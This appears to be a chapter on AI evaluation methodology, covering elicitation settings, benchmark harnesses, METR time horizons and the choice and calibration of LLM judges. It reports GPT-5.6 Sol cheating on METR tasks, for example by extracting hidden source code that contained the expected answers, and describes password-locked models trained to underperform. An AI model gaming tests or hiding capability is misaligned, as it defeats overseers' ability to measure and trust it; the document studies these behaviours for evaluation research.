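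Only one model was tested in all three ways, on 27 clips of a single experimental set-up. Its answers didn't fit the power-law assumption. When Khanbayov and colleagues halved and doubled the ruler's scale, the exponents they calculated had opposite signs. In that case, even a complete set of tests doesn't identify which inputs the model uses, because its response to a change depends on the video and the size of the change.

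## Elicitation settings and models of capability

Configurations A and B differed only in how they marked the assistant's replies. Elicitation settings change the replies themselves, so a score can be wrong even if every mark is right. Whether the score is too high or too low depends on what the evaluation is meant to estimate.

### The direction of elicitation bias

Suppose an evaluator tests a coding agent. It completes 50% of the tasks with a plain prompt and a small token budget, and 58% with better tools and ten times the budget. It would complete 60% with the best set-up anyone could build, but it completes 48% for ordinary users, who mostly write short prompts.

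A regulator worried about misuse wants to know the most the agent can do. The plain setting underestimates this by 10 points and the heavy setting by 2. A company that plans to give the agent to its staff wants to know how it performs in typical use, which the plain setting overestimates by 2 points and the heavy setting by 10.

If each heavy run costs ten times as much, the same money buys either 400 plain runs or 40 heavy ones:

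| Setting | Variance | Total error for the most it can do | Total error for typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 400 tasks | 0.0006 | 0.0106 | 0.0010 |
| Heavy, 40 tasks | 0.0061 | 0.0065 | 0.0161 |

An evaluator who selects by variance alone would choose the plain setting for both estimands. That choice is right for the company, but the regulator should accept ten times the variance to remove most of the bias.

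Human labels don't help here, because experts who checked the plain runs would confirm that the agent failed half of the tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the system needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around a model, also called a scaffold) and 99.9% with another.

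The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces old material with a condensed version. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

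| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

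ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. Deciding what to remember is part of the ability it wants to measure, so 62.7% does not underestimate that ability. 62.7% is also the right figure to compare with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

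The Provider Adapter score estimates how well Astra plays when it can use OpenAI's memory features. It is more relevant to developers who build products with those features, for whom 62.7% is far too low an estimate. But 99.9% doesn't estimate how often Astra succeeds in ordinary use. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work. The same caution applies to the claim that Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize measured this with the Provider Adapter, but OpenAI's launch announcement quotes the claim without mentioning that condition.

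Neither harness is meant to find the most a model can do. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planning tools. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had officially scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, since 62.7% is from maximum effort and 99.9% is from high effort. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2. The 99.9% is also the best of six adapter scores that average 98.3%, so picking the best one could account for only a point or two of the gap. At low effort, the gap between the harnesses is 80.5 points. An evaluator therefore can't add the elicitation bias measured at one effort level to a score from another.

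OpenAI had already investigated the effect of memory on GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one-sixth as many output tokens.

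OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses these settings in its own products, so they are less likely to suit only this benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the evaluator reports them and their cost. He rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format.

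### Tuning on one set and testing on another

Evaluators who want to measure the most a system can do usually try several settings and keep the best score. This inflates the result, just as submitting many variants of a model to a leaderboard does. Suppose eight settings all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on a different random sample of 100 tasks. The highest of the eight scores would be about 57% on average. Using the same 100 tasks for every setting reduces this bias, because an easy sample raises all eight scores together.

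The remedy, as with choosing among judges, is to choose the setting on one set of tasks and report its score on another. The second score is unbiased for the chosen setting, but that setting may not be the best of the eight if their true rates differ. On average, the chosen setting's score on the first set overestimates the best setting's true rate, and its score on the second set either underestimates that rate or matches it. Reporting both scores gives a rough range for the best setting's rate, although each still has sampling error.

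Tuning can also fail to improve performance. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition whose author found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. The entry performed best with all of its extra components switched off.

The scores also have to come from comparable sets of games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private set that ARC Prize uses for official scores. The Decoder's headline compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's official 30.2%. If the two settings raised Sol's official score in the same proportion as its public score, it would be about 22%, below Opus 5's.

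New tasks of the same type also can't show whether a harness is too specialized. A harness with built-in knowledge of how ARC games work might do as well on hidden games as on public ones but fail on everything else. To estimate performance on other kinds of work, the evaluator needs tasks from outside the benchmark.

### Looking for a plateau

Evaluators can check whether elicitation is too weak by increasing the token budget or the number of attempts until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it underestimates the most the system can do.

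A plateau is weaker evidence that the bias has gone, because it shows only that more of one resource no longer helps. Changing another setting might still raise the score a lot. With the Standard harness, Astra gained 4.5 points from high to extra high effort and 3.4 points from extra high to maximum. If further gains kept shrinking by the same ratio, the score would level off at about 73%. Yet with the other harness, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort.

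The evaluator also has to plot scores against the tokens or money that each run actually used, because a setting's label is a poor substitute for either. Astra's maximum-effort run with the Standard harness cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning, so a chart of score against cost would look very different from a chart of score against effort.

Repeated attempts can produce a false plateau. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per attempt on two-fifths of the tasks, a 5% chance on one-fifth, and no chance on the rest. If one success is enough, its expected scores are:

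| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 60% |

Going from five attempts to ten adds only 5 points, so an evaluator might stop there, 12 points short of the limit. The 60% figure is relevant only if users could recognize a success among 100 attempts. Someone trying to break into a computer would know when an attack had worked, but someone asking for medical advice might not know which answer was right. Guessing is also a problem, because ten independent random guesses on a four-option question include the correct answer 94% of the time.

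### Testing elicitation on a hidden capability

In all of these checks, the evaluator doesn't know the system's true limit. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide a known capability. They take a model that performs well on some task and train it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Another team then tries to recover the original performance without the password.

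Suppose the model originally solved 70% of the tasks and solves 20% after the training. If careful prompting raises this to 30%, it recovers 10 of the 50 missing points, or 20%. If brief further training on worked examples raises it to 65%, that recovers 90%. An evaluator who relied only on prompting would have good reason to doubt that a low score reflected a lack of ability.

The evaluator should report these recovery rates but not use them to correct another system's score. The researchers created this weakness deliberately, and a method that undoes it may work better or worse against a poor prompt, a missing tool or a model that underperforms for some other reason. Dividing a new system's score by 0.9 would assume that its capability is hidden in the same way and to the same degree.

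### METR's time horizon

Even with suitable elicitation, an evaluator needs a measurement model to turn successes and failures into a statement about capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports time horizons. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) warns that the time horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently.

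METR can't read the horizon directly from the results, so it fits a logistic curve to them. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions from March 2026, METR (2026) gives the formula as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β = 0.6, for example, it is only about 71 minutes.

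The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, in which METR repeatedly redraws the families of similar tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, then refits the curve. They show how much the horizon might change with another sample of tasks, and often range from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. But each refit uses the same type of curve and the same estimates of how long tasks take people, so the intervals leave out any error in these assumptions.

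The curve's shape matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so the fit becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

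Errors in task length also tend to raise the measured horizon of the best models. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true value. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to have times that are too high, so a model that completes them looks more capable than it is. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

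| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Extrapolation to noise-free task lengths | 36% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

The first three rows concern model mismatch. The last row probably reflects sampling error, because METR traces the drop almost entirely to Opus 4.6's high scores on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. When METR applied the noise adjustment and used only private tasks, four versions of the curve gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, less than half the published figure. METR cautions against relying on these adjusted figures, since the noise adjustment could plausibly be anywhere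 from zero to 60%.

Most of the alternatives are still inside the published intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Adding tasks would reduce that uncertainty but not the mismatch. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours. If METR kept adding long tasks with guessed times, the interval could narrow around a horizon that is too high.

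The March analysis also includes a case where a simpler curve does better. METR tested how well each curve predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The most accurate version gave every AI model the same slope, even though their true slopes probably differ. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more error from variance than it removed from bias. The shared slope puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours. This doesn't prove that 8 hours is closer to the truth than 12, because the test measures accuracy over the whole range of tasks, not specifically near the horizon.

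### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A much larger disagreement arose in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts:

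| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The intervals reflect sampling error within each treatment. The rows differ because METR makes different assumptions about attempts that involved cheating, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove those differences.

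Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, suits an evaluator who wants to know how often the model completes tasks within the rules. It probably underestimates software skill, because the model might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of doing the work. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high horizon.

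The two larger estimates also depend heavily on the curve, since none of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. If β were 0.6, a model with a horizon of 270 hours would succeed at 79% of 30-hour tasks, and METR would have no tasks long enough to observe its success rate fall to 50%. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

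A better elicitation setting might be more useful than a better statistical treatment. METR believes prompts and exact task wording influence how often models cheat. An evaluator who wants to measure software skill could fix the exploitable bugs, reword the instructions and rerun the affected tasks.

METR has since changed its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

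In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter time horizons than extrapolations from METR's chart. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. If he is right, METR's chart could be accurate for those tasks but greatly overestimate performance on messier work.

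### One set of answers, four models of capability

METR varied the curve but kept the same idea of capability. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) compare four ideas of what a benchmark score measures. They tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight language and reasoning tasks, such as choosing a rhyming word or spotting a sarcastic sentence.

The simplest approach, classical test theory, treats capability as average accuracy. Item response theory, the basis of Balkır and colleagues' adaptive tests, also accounts for the difficulty of each question. The two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order, but one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, while its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on the task with easier questions. The methods estimate different quantities, so neither result is wrong.

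The other two approaches estimate separate skills. A cognitive diagnostic model uses the evaluator's list of the skills each task requires. A Bayesian network also allows some skills to depend on others. The network gave the AI models noticeably higher scores for social reasoning than the diagnostic model did. It could attribute their poor results at recommending films to poor knowledge of the world, a skill missing from the diagnostic model.

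Jo and Wilson also tested the assumption that a question's wording only adds noise. They describe an observed score as

score = capability + wording effect + settings effect + context effect + noise,

where the settings include temperature and the context includes the system prompt. If an evaluator uses a single wording and one group of settings throughout, their effects don't average out as the number of questions grows.

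One study compared models' performance on the original wording of each question with their average performance over 20 rephrasings. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points, and whether the original wording helped or hurt depended on the model. On a rhyming task, it disadvantaged one Llama model but favoured a Qwen and a Gemma model. On a task about judging causes, two larger models scored below smaller ones from the same families with the original wording but above them with the rephrasings. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were about 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on a set of hard science questions.

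Averaging over rephrasings narrowed the confidence intervals, but this alone doesn't show that the new averages are closer to the truth. They are unbiased only if the wording effects average to zero over the rephrasings. Jo and Wilson argue that bias falls when the rephrasings resemble natural questions more closely than the original wording does. But a closer resemblance only lowers the limit on how large the bias can be, so a particular set of rephrasings could still have a larger bias than the original question.

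They recommend that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, what structure they assume the tasks have, which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed, and whether the conclusions survive other plausible models of capability. For the coding agent, the card would at least make clear whether 58% was meant to describe the agent's limits or its typical performance.

### When more is not better

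All of these models of capability assume that a more capable system is at least as likely to succeed as a less capable one. This assumption is wrong for a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way, because a system can fail by having too much of it or too little. For example, suppose a system must choose the option with the highest expected value from $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The correct choice is the second, which has an expected value of $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both fail.

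Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give each question a range within which a system's propensity should lie. The probability of success is

p = A × σ(a(x − l)) × σ(a(u − x)),

where x is the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range, a controls how sharply success falls at each limit, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The factor A makes the probability equal 1 in the middle of the range. They also make the curve steeper for narrow ranges, so that the probability is close to one half at the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the usual one-sided curve for a capability.

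In the paper's gamble example, the range is −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. With the paper's formula and a basic steepness of 1, a system at −1 is certain to succeed, while systems at −5 and 3 each have about a 4% chance. An evaluator who fitted a one-sided curve to such questions would give those two systems the same low ability, which would hide that the first needs to become more cautious and the second less.

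Elicitation also works differently for propensities, because it can push a system in either direction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models system prompts at seven levels, from strongly encouraging one tendency to strongly encouraging its opposite. They measured preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the prompt's level and the measured propensity was at least 0.90. But Nemotron barely responded to the introversion prompts, with a correlation of 0.12.

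An evaluator has to decide whether to measure a model's default tendency or how far prompts could shift it. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 had a risk score of −2.79, close to the reckless end of the scale. Most other models were much nearer the middle by default, so a test that used only default settings would not show how easily prompts could move them.

GPT-4.1 set the ranges by applying written rubrics to each question, so the estimated propensities could be biased if it misjudged where success begins and ends. Some estimates are also very imprecise. When a prompt strongly discouraged the model o1 from answering beyond its knowledge, its estimated propensity was −13.7 ± 393. This can happen when a system's propensity is far outside the range that the questions cover, because moving it even further barely changes the predicted answers.

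Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether a model's propensities help predict which questions it will get right. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On benchmarks left out of the training data, adding propensities to capabilities raised AUROC by an average of 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks already in the training data, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been due to chance.

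These gains are small, and the experiment doesn't directly test the two-sided curve, because its predictor, a random forest, used the ranges without assuming any particular curve. The experiment supports measuring propensities alongside capabilities, but the case for the two-sided curve rests mainly on examples like the gamble, where both extremes fail.

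## Experiments that compare selection rules

Comparisons of selection rules have so far mostly used biases and variances known in advance. Researchers can also test a rule on real judges by using it to pick a configuration with one set of human labels, then checking that configuration against another set.

### Choosing among 32 judges of workplace tasks

Lyu and Thompson ran this kind of test on their worker ratings, which cover 515 workplace tasks. They left out one of their 33 configurations because it had scored less than a quarter of the responses. They then repeated these steps 1,000 times:

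1. Split the tasks at random into two halves.
2. On one half, pick the best configuration according to each rule.
3. On the other half, measure how far each pick's acceptance share is from the workers' share.

One rule picks the judge with the highest pair accuracy, which is how often the judge agrees with the workers about which of two responses to a task is better, with half credit for a tie. A second rule picks the judge whose acceptance share is closest to the workers' share, and a third picks the judge whose mean score is closest to theirs.

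| Rule | Most frequent pick | Average error in acceptance share | Average pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pair accuracy | Fine-tuned Qwen, shown rated examples (88% of splits) | 10.5 points | 0.657 |
| Smallest acceptance-share error | Fine-tuned Qwen, "analogical" prompt (99%) | 5.8 points | 0.639 |
| Smallest mean bias | GPT-OSS-120B (100%) | 17.3 points | 0.546 |

Choosing by the quantity the evaluator wants to report nearly halved the error compared with choosing by pair accuracy, and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. Both rules usually picked the same fine-tuned model but with different prompts, so comparing only models would have missed most of the reduction in error.

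The rule based on mean bias did worst because a judge can match the workers' mean score without matching the share of responses they accept. Suppose workers score five responses 3, 6, 8, 9 and 9. The mean is 7, and three of the five reach the acceptance threshold of 7. A judge that gives every response a 7 has the same mean but accepts all five. GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores bunch near the threshold, has a milder version of this problem. A judge with little mean bias can also accept too few responses. One of Lyu and Thompson's controls gave every response 6.92, the average rating in their training data. Its mean bias was only −0.05, but it accepted nothing because 6.92 is below the threshold.

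None of these rules uses variance, but leaving it out hardly matters with about 2,250 responses in each half. If the responses are independent, the variance of an acceptance share is at most about 0.0001, while the square of a 5.8-point error is 0.0034. Choosing by acceptance-share error is therefore close to choosing by total error in this experiment. Choosing by variance alone would have done much worse, because the configuration with the smallest variance under the usual formula is the near-constant Llama-3.3-70B, whose acceptance share was 36.8 points too high.

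Even the best rule did worse than using no judge. The half of the data used for choosing contains about 2,250 worker ratings. If the ratings are independent, their average would estimate the acceptance share with a standard error of about 1 point. An evaluator with that many labels from the right population doesn't need a judge to estimate the share.

The experiment has two other important limits. Lyu and Thompson had already inspected every configuration's results on these tasks, so they treat the experiment as a description of this set of judges and don't claim the same rules would do as well on a new benchmark. Each response has only one worker's rating, so when a judge disagrees with it, nobody can tell which is wrong. Workers' random mistakes, like those of the careless managers, can also shift the acceptance share.

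Lyu and Thompson repeated one comparison on new tasks and workers, with the criteria for success fixed in advance. They switched the fine-tuned Qwen judge from scoring responses one at a time to scoring several together after seeing rated examples. On the new data, the rank correlation with individual worker ratings rose from 0.216 to 0.250, but the correlation with the workers' average for each occupation fell from 0.201 to 0.093. Choosing the prompt by agreement on individual responses would therefore have made the judge's occupation averages worse. This reversal appeared clearly only in versions of one fine-tuned model. The workers' occupation averages are also very noisy, so even an excellent judge would have a low correlation with them.

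### Correcting the judges instead of choosing one

Lyu and Thompson also tested whether calibration made the choice of judge matter less. They used isotonic calibration, which replaces each judge score with the average worker rating expected for that score and never gives a higher score a lower replacement. They fitted it on four-fifths of the tasks at a time and tested it on the rest. The mean bias fell to 0.003 points or less for all 32 judges.

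This calibration corrected the mean but not the acceptance share, the fraction of responses scoring at least 7. The median error in that share fell from 24.0 percentage points with raw scores to 10.7 with calibrated scores. Averaging pulls the calibrated scores toward the middle, so fewer of them reach the threshold than worker ratings do. Calibrating each score to the probability that a worker would accept the response reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less.

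However, Lyu and Thompson got equally small errors without a judge when they applied the same correction after scoring every response as the share of responses accepted in the other tasks. After calibration, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, so the calibrated estimate was accurate mainly because of the worker labels.

Because the relationship is so weak, prediction-powered inference can reduce the standard error by at most about 4.3%, the same reduction as adding about 9% more labels. Lyu and Thompson tested it with 5% to 50% of the ratings labelled. With raw judge scores and a tuned weight, the standard error was 0.96 to 1.02 times that from the labels alone. Giving the judge full weight made it up to 1.8 times as large. When they calibrated the scores first, the intervals were wider than with human labels alone at every number of labels they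 tried.

They also trained a simple regression to predict worker ratings from the words in each response. Its pair accuracy was 0.643, compared with 0.658 for the best judge and 0.631 for the median judge. The regression had 36,649 ratings to learn from, which most of the judges did not, but its result shows that a judge can reach a typical pair accuracy without understanding the task.

### How much the scale, the prompt and the model matter

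Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They systematically varied the parts of the judge's configuration, which makes each part's effect easier to see.

The rating tasks used sentences generated to have different levels of sentiment or toxicity. Ten people rated each sentence for the sentiment task, and 15 rated each sentence for the toxicity task, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten models then rated about 500 sentences for each task, using three levels of prompt detail and four numerical scales, which gave 120 judge designs per task. In a separate classification task, the same models were shown the official answers to difficult exam questions and decided whether 600 other answers to those questions were correct. Three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 designs for this task.

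A design's mean rating differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points on average, and 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3 points. The judges classified 96.5% of the exam answers correctly, and the worst design classified 92.7% correctly.

The table shows the average change when only one choice varies. Leniency is the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes.

| Choice varied | Sentiment bias | Toxicity bias | Accuracy | Leniency |
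|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 points | 0.19 points | – | – |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 points | 0.15 points | 0.4% | 18.1% |
| Model | 0.08 points | 0.15 points | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| Reasoning effort | – | – | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Some individual changes had much larger effects than these averages. Changing only the scale moved the toxicity bias by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the scale's range. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Detailed prompts reduced this overrating. Without that scale, the toxicity judges differed by only 0.07 points on average. Changing only the model moved the bias by up to 0.39 points for sentiment and 0.53 for toxicity.

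The changes in leniency look even larger. Wrong passes made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt but only 52.4% with the longest, and changing the model could move leniency by 56.1 percentage points. However, leniency describes only the few answers that a judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors on 600 answers. With the short prompt's leniency, about 17 errors would be wrong passes and 4 would be wrong failures, so the pass rate would be about 2.2 points too high. With the long prompt's, about 11 would be wrong passes and 10 wrong failures, and the pass rate would be only about 0.2 points too high. So a drop of 28.9 points in leniency changes the reported score by about 2 points, which is small for many purposes but could reverse the order of two closely matched systems.

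For estimating a pass rate, the longer prompt in this example would have about one-tenth of the short prompt's bias. This also weakens Vaugrante and Hagendorff's recommendation to prefer minimal prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort, which they make because these choices barely affect accuracy. Their advice to check the direction of errors as well as accuracy is more useful.

The high accuracy partly reflects how the correct verdicts were decided. If at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed about an answer, as they did for 553 of the 600 answers, the majority verdict counted as the truth. Average accuracy therefore could not have been below about 90%, even if the majority had been wrong about all 553 and every judge had been wrong about the other 47. The comparisons between designs are more trustworthy than the overall accuracy, but they also miss any mistake that nearly all the judges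 share.

The human ratings are a better reference and don't have this problem. The judges still agreed closely with them, whereas Lyu and Thompson found that the median judge scored responses 1.18 points too low on a nine-point scale. This is probably because the tasks differ in difficulty. It is easier to say how positive a single sentence is than whether a manager would accept a draft report. Even between the two rating tasks, the design mattered more for toxicity, where people also disagreed more with one another.

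The best model depended on the prompt and scale. Five models ranked first for sentiment under at least one combination of the two, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first under four of the twelve toxicity combinations and ninth under two others. An evaluator who picks a model using one prompt, and then a prompt for that model, could therefore miss the best combination. A panel is a safer choice if there are too few labels to compare every combination. Averaging three judges based on different models reduced the average deviation by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

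### Searching thousands of configurations

Testing every combination is expensive when there are many choices. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, developed a cheaper search for judges that compare two answers. They considered 4,480 configurations, combining seven open-weight models, four temperatures, 80 prompts and two ways of handling answer order (showing one order or averaging over both). The prompts differed in how the judge reported its preference, whether it saw an example, whether it had to explain itself or answer the question first, and whether it used a structured output format.

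They used human votes from Chatbot Arena and eliminated weak configurations in stages:

| Stage | Configurations | Comparisons judged by each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,480 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 400 | 3,548 |

This approach, called multi-fidelity search, starts with rough measurements that need few judgments and saves precise ones for promising candidates. It needed about 4.7 million judgments, compared with 15.9 million for testing every configuration fully.

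At each stage, Salinas and colleagues kept configurations that offered a good compromise between low cost and high agreement with human votes. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. They gave priority to configurations that no other dominated, then set these aside and repeated the process on the rest. This kept some cheap judges with moderate agreement as well as expensive ones with high agreement.

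Most of the thousandfold saving in the title came from scoring judges on how often they agree with individual human votes, instead of on how closely their rankings of systems match people's. Evaluators often use the ranking measure, which requires a judge to score many answers from every system. Salinas and colleagues found that this rank correlation was too noisy to tell good judges apart. With 6,500 judgments and the same prompt, a 32-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.90 ± 0.05 and a 72-billion-parameter model had 0.88 ± 0.07. Their agreement rates with individual votes were 0.48 and 0.50, each ± 0.006. The search cost about $2,100, while they estimate that testing all the configurations by rank correlation would have cost over $2 million.

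They then tested the best small, medium and large judges on 3,000 comparisons they had not used in the search. The large judge agreed with people 49% of the time, compared with 50% for Arena-Hard, an established judge, running on GPT-4o mini. The large judge cost $0.48 per thousand judgments, and Arena-Hard cost $1.20. The agreement rates are low partly because people could declare a tie, so random guessing would score 33%. Choosing the longer answer scored 42%.

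The search also shows which parts of a configuration interact. Including an example in the prompt helped large models but hurt small ones. Prompts that worked well for one large model usually worked well for another. The correlation was 0.94 between Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, but only 0.65 between Qwen 2.5 72B and its 7B version. Asking the judge for an explanation or its own answer generally reduced agreement. These models predate today's reasoning models, for which the best prompts may differ.

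Salinas and colleagues optimized agreement and cost, so their results don't establish which judge has the smallest total error. Dorner and colleagues showed that two judges with the same agreement rate can have very different biases. When Salinas and colleagues later measured how well the chosen judges ranked 20 systems, the medium judge had a correlation of 0.93 and the large one 0.86, although the large one agreed with more individual votes. The difference is within the noise, but it gives no sign that the judge with higher agreement ranks systems better. They checked one kind of bias and found that judges with higher agreement changed their verdict less often when the two answers swapped places. They warn that the search might worsen other biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

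### How the target and the answer format change the winner

The best instrument can also depend on what it is meant to detect. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) compared two instruments for detecting unwanted behaviour in 720 replies from AI companions. For half of the replies, the system prompt encouraged the companion to flatter the user, foster dependence or invent shared memories. The behaviour appeared in only 61.4% of those replies, so Shin scored each instrument separately on whether it detected the prompt's encouragement (exposure) and whether it detected the behaviour itself (manifestation).

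One instrument was a small auditor, a model with 146 million parameters whose internal representation of a reply is fed to a simple classifier. The other was a frontier language model acting as a judge. The table gives each instrument's AUROC for telling positive replies from negative ones.

| Answer format | Target | Small auditor | Frontier judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor gives a score, judge says yes or no | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.718 |
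| | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Both give a score | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.834 |
| | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Both say yes or no | Exposure | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| | Manifestation | 0.660 | 0.811 |

In their usual formats, the auditor is better at detecting exposure and the judge is better at detecting manifestation. When both use the same format, they are statistically indistinguishable on exposure, and the judge is clearly better on manifestation. Changing the target shifts the gap between them by about 0.2 in every format.

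The effect of the format is harder to isolate because the question changed with it. The judge's yes-or-no answers were always to a question about manifestation, whereas its scores answered a separate question for each target. The better result for scores on exposure could come partly from the better-matched question. The manifestation labels also came from a single automatic judge, so some of the frontier judge's advantage may be agreement between two similar models. Shin calls for human labels to settle this.

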